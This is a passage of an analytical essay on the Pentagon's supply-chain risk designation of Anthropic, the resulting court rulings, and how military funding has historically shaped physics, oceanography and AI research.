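The wording of the two laws explains some of the disagreement. The 2010 law refers to an "adversary", while the 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. A supplier that openly builds in restrictions fits more easily under the second definition. But "manipulate" comes after "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so a reader could reasonably think that Congress had hostile acts in mind. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) takes a similar view and criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words described the threats it was worried about.

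The judges were also reviewing different actions. Lin reviewed the president's order to every agency and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings, both of which went well beyond buying equipment. The Washington court reviewed only the exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain. The Pentagon may therefore be allowed to exclude Claude but not to tell other businesses to stop dealing with its maker.

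The wording can't explain everything, though, because the courts disagreed about why the Pentagon acted. Lin concluded from the angry posts and the memo's complaints about the press that the Pentagon was punishing speech. The Washington majority treated the dispute as one about a contract term. It also seems to have given the Pentagon more benefit of the doubt on security, while Lin thought officials had undermined their own account by continuing to negotiate with a supposed saboteur.

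On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the petition, in which Anthropic says the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also argues that the secretary skipped the notice Congress required. Morse thinks the full court will probably take the case, since it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided by 20 November, and it seems not to have decided by early December either.

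### Moving work off Claude

The Pentagon's removal order set a deadline of about 1 September. Lin's injunction in March blocked the designation under the 2010 law, but the designation under the 2018 law stayed in force, so Anthropic could work with civilian agencies but remained barred from defence contracts. *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (Lee, Ramsden and Baptista, 2026) points out that the August ruling also left this second designation in force.

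It isn't clear how much classified work has moved off Claude. The Clearinghouse writes that the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and began removing Claude, but in the California case, the government argued that Anthropic's federal contracts had not yet ended. Replacing Claude in the Maven Smart System would require retesting the whole system, because another model may produce different output from the same report. The companies that signed up in May gave the Pentagon several possible replacements, but rushing the change during a war creates a safety risk of its own.

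The government still wanted Anthropic's technology. In April, according to news reports that Lin cited, the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, started using Anthropic's new Mythos model. The same month, Amodei met White House officials to discuss working together on it. Mythos is especially useful for finding weaknesses in software, and officials may have thought that this benefit outweighed the risk. Even so, their interest makes it harder to believe that they saw Anthropic as a likely saboteur.

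The Justice Department told the California court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. They could even use it as a general tool to write software for a national security system, unless the Pentagon separately told them not to. But these assurances concerned the designation that Lin later struck down, so a cautious contractor might not rely on them under the other designation.

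### What other developers could learn

A developer that wants limits on military use will probably do better if it settles them before the customer depends on its model. It could tie a ban on autonomous weapons to a test, with an agreed error rate and a date for reviewing the results. The Pentagon might still refuse, but the argument would then be about evidence both sides could examine. A developer should also agree in advance who decides in an emergency, since Anthropic's reported offer of exceptions by telephone became part of the case against it.

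OpenAI's experience suggests that the Pentagon will accept some limits if the contract presents them as consistent with existing law. Such limits are easier to win but may be weaker, because the government has a lot of influence over how the law is interpreted and can change its own policies.

The Washington ruling has a more troubling implication for safety work, because the majority used Anthropic's own descriptions of how it trains Claude to behave well as evidence that the model was a risk. Every frontier lab trains its models to refuse some requests, and the government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. If the ruling stands, a lab's lawyers may advise it to publish less about its safety training, which would leave outside researchers with less to check.

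The effect could spread beyond AI labs. CCIA, a technology trade association, warns in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position. CCIA supported Anthropic in court, so it isn't neutral, but its members do have to decide whether to argue with the Pentagon about their own contracts.

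It is less clear how much the threat changed what the labs do. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions during ordinary negotiations, then kept the last two even when it expected to lose billions of dollars. Google signed its classified agreement about two months after the designation, and the threat may have influenced that decision. But Google had deleted its promise not to build weapons a year earlier, and it wanted the work.

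## How much the money explains

Google might have signed its classified agreement in April 2026 even if the Pentagon had never threatened Anthropic. The same doubt applies to every period since the 1950s, because military money usually accompanied changes in AI development that researchers and companies often had other reasons to make. Historians of physics have argued about a very similar problem for almost 40 years, and economists have found a few cases where they can measure the money's effect.

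### The dispute over Cold War physics

In 1987 the historian Paul Forman published "Behind quantum electronics", an article on American physics between 1940 and 1960. Quantum electronics is the branch of physics that produced the laser. Forman argued that military patrons had turned physics towards their own ends, and that physicists who felt free had only "the illusion of autonomy" (quoted in Wang 1995, *The politics of big science in the Cold War*).

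In a lecture at MIT, Kaiser (2020) goes through Forman's extensive counts. Funding for basic physics research in the United States grew 25-fold in about 15 years, starting just before the Second World War. Defence agencies supplied 96% of it in 1949 and 98% in 1954, although Congress had created the civilian NSF in between. These shares include the Atomic Energy Commission, which was nominally civilian but ran the nuclear weapons complex.

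Another historian, Daniel Kevles, replied in 1990 with *Cold war and hot physics*. He accepts that defence agencies were the main patrons of civilian science from 1945 to 1957, but points out that physics flourished under them, including particle physics, which had little direct military use. In his view, the armed forces had not lured physicists away from a "true basic physics", because physics had no undistorted course to leave. Most physicists welcomed the new variety in their field and did not mind contributing to national security.

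Forman and Kevles would accept different evidence. Forman would ask where the money came from and whether research moved towards devices that the armed forces wanted. He would give little weight to physicists' contentment, since people can feel free when they are not. Kevles would ask whether fields without military uses also grew and whether physicists wanted to do the work.

Forman and Kevles also compare the real history with different alternatives. Forman imagines a physics with similar resources but other aims, while Kevles asks what physics would have looked like without the military money. Forman could therefore see a laser laboratory of 1960 as a distortion and Kevles could see it as a bonus, even if they agreed on every fact about it.

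Later research has mostly supported a milder version of Forman's argument. *Device Physics vis-à-vis Fundamental Physics in Cold War America* (2006) uses the papers of physicists in quantum electronics and quantum optics, the fields where Forman's argument should be strongest. It finds that physicists who worked on military devices were also pursuing fundamental problems. This makes it less likely that device work displaced fundamental work, but the finding can't show how the physicists would have divided their time with a different funder.

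Wang's own subject, a two-mile-long particle accelerator at Stanford, fits neither side's argument well. When Stanford asked the government to fund it in 1957, the physicists justified it almost entirely by its value to their field. They privately hoped the Office of Naval Research would pay, because it gave universities more autonomy than the Atomic Energy Commission, which scientists accused of micromanagement. So a military patron could be less intrusive than a civilian one. But the Commission justified its accelerators to Congress by citing competition with the Soviet Union, and without that competition the physicists might not have got such expensive machines from anyone.

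Historians of AI divide in much the same way. Edwards's claim that air defence shaped the idea of intelligence resembles Forman's argument, and Norberg and O'Neill's account of early grants that came with few constraints is closer to Kevles's.

### What the Navy left unstudied

Oceanography offers another kind of evidence, which doesn't depend on how free the scientists felt. For several decades the Office of Naval Research was the only patron of US ocean research, according to *Exploring the Depths of Scientific Patronage*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of a 2021 book by the historian Naomi Oreskes. Oreskes looked for subjects the field had neglected as well as those it had studied.

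Watkins and Ohnesorge describe some of her findings in *Science on a Mission*, their review of the book. The Navy needed sonar to work, so it paid for research on the thermocline, the layer where the ocean's temperature changes quickly with depth. This research contributed to an important theory of how deep water circulates. Marine biology was irrelevant to the Navy's mission, and scientists did very little of it with Navy money. As a result, they also did little research on the harm that Navy technology might do to underwater life.

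The gap became obvious after the Cold War, when oceanographers proposed to measure the ocean's temperature by sending loud pulses of sound through it. Marine biologists and members of the public objected that this might hurt whales and other mammals. The oceanographers had not expected the objection and had little good evidence to answer it. Oreskes calls such gaps "domains of ignorance".

The equivalent in AI would be a lack of research on harm to people who are neither the military's staff nor its allies. DARPA's safety programmes left such gaps, but the frontier labs filled some of them with private money, and AI never depended on one funder as completely as oceanography did. The comparison therefore fits the AI laboratories of the 1960s better than it fits OpenAI.

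Oreskes also gives a reason to be careful with scientists' memories. People in her field joked about dressing up proposals as military research to please the Navy, but she more often found that oceanographers later played down military motives that had been real. For example, the Navy wanted the deep-sea submersible Alvin for underwater warfare and salvage, though many accounts say that scientific curiosity led to it. Scientists could not use Alvin for basic research until it had spent three years on strategic missions.

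Scientists' memories are weaker evidence than the contracts and budgets. Edward Feigenbaum recalled DARPA staff inventing military justifications for Stanford's AI projects, and Allen Newell recalled that there were no constraints in the 1960s. Both accounts may well be true, but scientists who had been steered might remember those years in the same way.

### Does defence spending draw in private research?

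Governments may favour industries that are already growing or support ones that are in trouble, so a simple comparison of public and private research spending would be misleading. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) avoids this problem by using predicted changes in defence research spending, which depend more on wars and politics than on an industry's prospects. Its data cover industries in many of the richer countries and individual firms in France.

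When government-funded research in an industry or firm rose by 10%, private research spending there rose by an extra 5% to 6% on average. In an industry where the government pays for $100 million of research a year and companies pay for $400 million, another $10 million from the government would bring in roughly $20 million to $24 million from the companies.

A military funder can therefore influence more research than it pays for. This fits Strategic Computing, which attracted a lot of private investment into AI in the 1980s. However, the estimate covers only the amount of research and doesn't show whether companies changed its direction or did it more carefully. It is also an average across many industries and may not apply to frontier labs, which already spend far more on research than the Pentagon has offered them.

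### What happens when the funder specifies the product

*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) examines research awards that the US Air Force gives to small businesses. The usual calls for proposals are very specific, such as one for an electrically conductive coating to replace the silver paint on advanced aircraft. In 2018 the Air Force added open calls, in which a firm could propose any technology it thought the service might need. It ran both kinds at the same time and used the same review process for each.

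Evaluators scored each proposal independently, and the money available determined how many firms won. A firm that narrowly won was probably very similar to one that narrowly lost, so the award is the most likely reason for any later difference between them. The main sample was 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won such an award before.

| Later outcome | Effect of winning an open award | Effect of winning a specified award |
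|---|---|---|
| Pentagon contract outside the small-business programme | 11.4 percentage points more likely | No clear effect |
| Venture capital investment | About 12 points more likely | No clear effect |
| Patent | 8.9 points more likely | Less likely, on weak evidence |
| Another small-business award | No clear effect | More likely, on weak evidence |

The open awards did better even though they were only about $50,000 each, compared with $150,000 for the specified ones. This may be partly because they attracted younger firms from places like Silicon Valley. Howell and colleagues checked this with 507 firms that had applied to specified calls before an open one. Winning an open award still made these firms about 15 percentage points more likely to get a later Pentagon contract. Among the specified calls, winners also produced more patents when the call was broader.

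The estimates are imprecise, and two of the researchers had government ties. Jason Rathje worked for the Air Force, and Sabrina Howell was an unpaid government employee for the study. But the comparison is much better controlled than the one between DARPA's Autonomous Land Vehicle and NavLab, where the teams differed in many ways. The results suggest that when a funder specifies the product, firms learn to win the next award and don't invent much that anyone else wants.

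An open call can still steer a firm toward military work. Firms answering the Air Force's open calls could choose their own technology, but they had to find an Air Force use for it, and many more of them then became military suppliers. The weapons company Anduril got its first government contract through an open award in 2019 and had won at least $756 million in military contracts by the end of 2023. Researchers funded by J.C.R. Licklider's grants in the 1960s similarly kept working on their own problems but came to depend on ARPA.

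So the freedom to choose goals protects the content of research better than it protects a developer's independence. Howell and colleagues didn't measure safety, and a $50,000 award to a small firm is very different from an agreement with OpenAI.

### Military contracts compared with revenue

OpenAI's 2025 agreement has a $200 million ceiling and now runs for two years, so it is worth at most $100 million a year. OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fortune summarised in December. The agreement could therefore supply at most 0.2% of OpenAI's revenue.

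The ceiling mattered more in the summer of 2025. OpenAI said in June that its annualised revenue had reached $10 billion. The Information reported in July that Anthropic's was about $4 billion, and Bloomberg reported that xAI expected about $500 million in revenue that year. All three companies' agreements had the same ceiling.

| Recipient | Military share of its money |
|---|---|
| Basic physics research in the US, 1954 | 98% |
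| Carnegie Mellon's research, recently | 42% |
| xAI, summer 2025 | At most 20% |
| Anthropic, summer 2025 | At most 2.5% |
| OpenAI, summer 2025 | At most 1% |
| OpenAI, late 2026 | At most 0.2% |

The figures for the labs cover only the prototype agreements, spread over two years. When OpenAI signed, the work was due to finish in about a year, so the company could have hoped for its agreement to bring in about 2% of its revenue. The $2.0 million that the Pentagon had legally committed by March 2026 was about 0.02% of OpenAI's annualised revenue at the time of signing. The full ceiling would have been a large part of income for only one of the three labs, xAI.

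Military business could still grow. In March 2026, Anthropic executives said in court that they expected more than $500 million in public-sector revenue that year and billions within five years, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. A lab may adapt to a customer it expects to become important, so the hope of later sales explains more than the payments so far do. But even the 2026 figure includes civilian agencies as well as the armed forces.

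### What a designation can cost

The Pentagon can do far more financial damage to a lab through the lab's other customers than by cancelling its own contracts with the lab. Anthropic's executives expected the government's actions to cost the company more than $150 million in annual revenue from existing and expected Pentagon contracts. Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, said the loss across the whole business could reach "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026. Even a $2 billion loss would be about 13 times the loss from Pentagon contracts and 20 times the most the prototype agreement could pay in a year.

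Many of these customers were not buying AI for the armed forces. Anthropic's executives told the court that the dispute with the Pentagon had disrupted talks worth about $180 million with financial institutions. One financial technology company halved a $10 million contract because of the "situation" with the Pentagon. Anthropic thought it might lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other companies that depend on the Pentagon.

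These were forecasts, and Anthropic made them while asking a court for urgent help, so it had a reason to stress the harm. The company has since said the designation did cost it billions, but it doesn't seem to have published a breakdown.

Rao's estimate also depended on how many customers took a "maximal reading" of the government's actions. Fortune reported that Anthropic read the formal designation as covering only work on defence contracts, a much narrower scope than Hegseth had announced. Much of the expected loss therefore came from customers who didn't know what the government would enforce. Such uncertainty can drive customers away for months, even if a judge later finds the threat unlawful.

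### Rival explanations for the labs' behaviour

Commercial competition explains a lot of what people blame on the military. Labs were secretive before they had large military contracts, and they would hurry to release models even if the armed forces bought nothing. Competition also makes small contracts more attractive, because a lab that turns one down may give a rival a head start with a large customer. Google probably dropped its weapons pledge partly for this reason. But Anthropic did not accept the Pentagon's terms in February 2026, and a company that cared only about competition probably would have.

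Rivalry with China is harder to assess, because leaders have a reason to mention it whether or not it influences their decisions. Robert Cooper, for example, promoted Strategic Computing by citing a Japanese threat that he didn't believe in. Today's executives may be more sincere, and Chinese models are much closer competitors than Japan's Fifth Generation computers were. The rivalry probably made military work easier to defend to employees and the public, but it explains the timing of Meta's policy change much better than the timing of Google's.

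The beliefs of a company's leaders can also explain why it seeks military work. In its complaint to the California court, Anthropic described an extensive partnership with the Pentagon and said it had developed Claude models to help protect national security. Leaders who share Dario Amodei's belief in arming democracies with AI might want military customers even if the contracts paid little. Their beliefs would also explain why Anthropic kept its two limits at great expense, which the prospect of revenue can't explain.

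Companies can easily claim such convictions afterwards, so the best evidence is what they give up for them. Google gave up a small contract for its principles in 2018, then dropped the weapons pledge when keeping it would have cost more. Anthropic's behaviour is stronger evidence of conviction, though its leaders may also have expected to lose staff and civilian customers if they gave in.

The state's legal powers are the best explanation for the events of 2026, because neither of Hegseth's threats depended on how much the Pentagon was paying Anthropic. They don't explain why OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google loosened their rules in 2024 and early 2025, because there seems to be no sign that officials were threatening the companies then.

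### Developers in other countries

Pentagon contracts don't seem necessary for AI developers to accept military work, since the French company Mistral accepted it without one. Mistral released its first model in September 2023 under a standard open-source licence that doesn't forbid military use. In February 2025 it announced a partnership with Helsing, a German defence company, and in January 2026 the French armed forces ministry announced an agreement to use its models. Mistral may have had patriotic or commercial reasons, and the war in Ukraine had made defence work more respectable in Europe.

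The Chinese lab DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund, originally released its models under a licence that forbade military use. In January 2025 it released its R1 model under the MIT licence, a short standard text with no such ban. The simplest explanation for the change is that programmers prefer licences they already know. In June 2025 Reuters quoted a senior American official as saying that DeepSeek was helping China's military and intelligence services. The official's government was competing with China in technology, and the claim doesn't show whether DeepSeek gave any such help for money, because the law required it or out of conviction.

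Chinese labs are probably less able than American ones to refuse their government. A 2017 law requires Chinese organisations to support state intelligence work, whereas Anthropic could take the Pentagon to court and win part of its case. A Chinese lab that disagreed with the military might also keep quiet, so the lack of public disputes in China is not good evidence of agreement.

The comparison can show that Pentagon money wasn't necessary, but it can't rule out military influence in general, because France and China have armed forces of their own. Moretti and colleagues also found that government research spending in one country raises private research in the same industry abroad. American spending may therefore have affected Mistral and DeepSeek even if they received none of it.

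### Which explanation fits each period

| Period | Best explanation | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1950s and 1960s | Military money for the field's growth and choice of laboratories; researchers' own interests for most of the topics | No other patron spent as much, but work on chess and logic began before IPTO |
| 1970 to 1993 | Military money, together with the demand for useful results | The Pentagon paid for most federally funded AI research, and its officials could cut or restore whole lines of work |
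| Shared tests, 1980s to 2000s | Military money for their early spread in speech and language research; the field's growth for their later spread | Groups that DARPA didn't fund also took part |
| 2012 to 2023 | Commercial competition | Technology companies paid for most of the data and computing power |
| Looser company rules, 2024 and early 2025 | Competition between labs, with the hope of government business | The large prototype agreements came later, and the labs had other reasons to change |
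| Contract disputes, 2026 | The state's legal powers for the pressure; leaders' convictions for Anthropic's refusal | The designation threatened far more revenue than the contract offered |

The explanation for 2024 and early 2025 is the least certain, because the companies made those decisions in private. Their internal sales forecasts from that time would show how much government business they expected to gain. Anthropic's forecasts for 2026 became public only because it sued.
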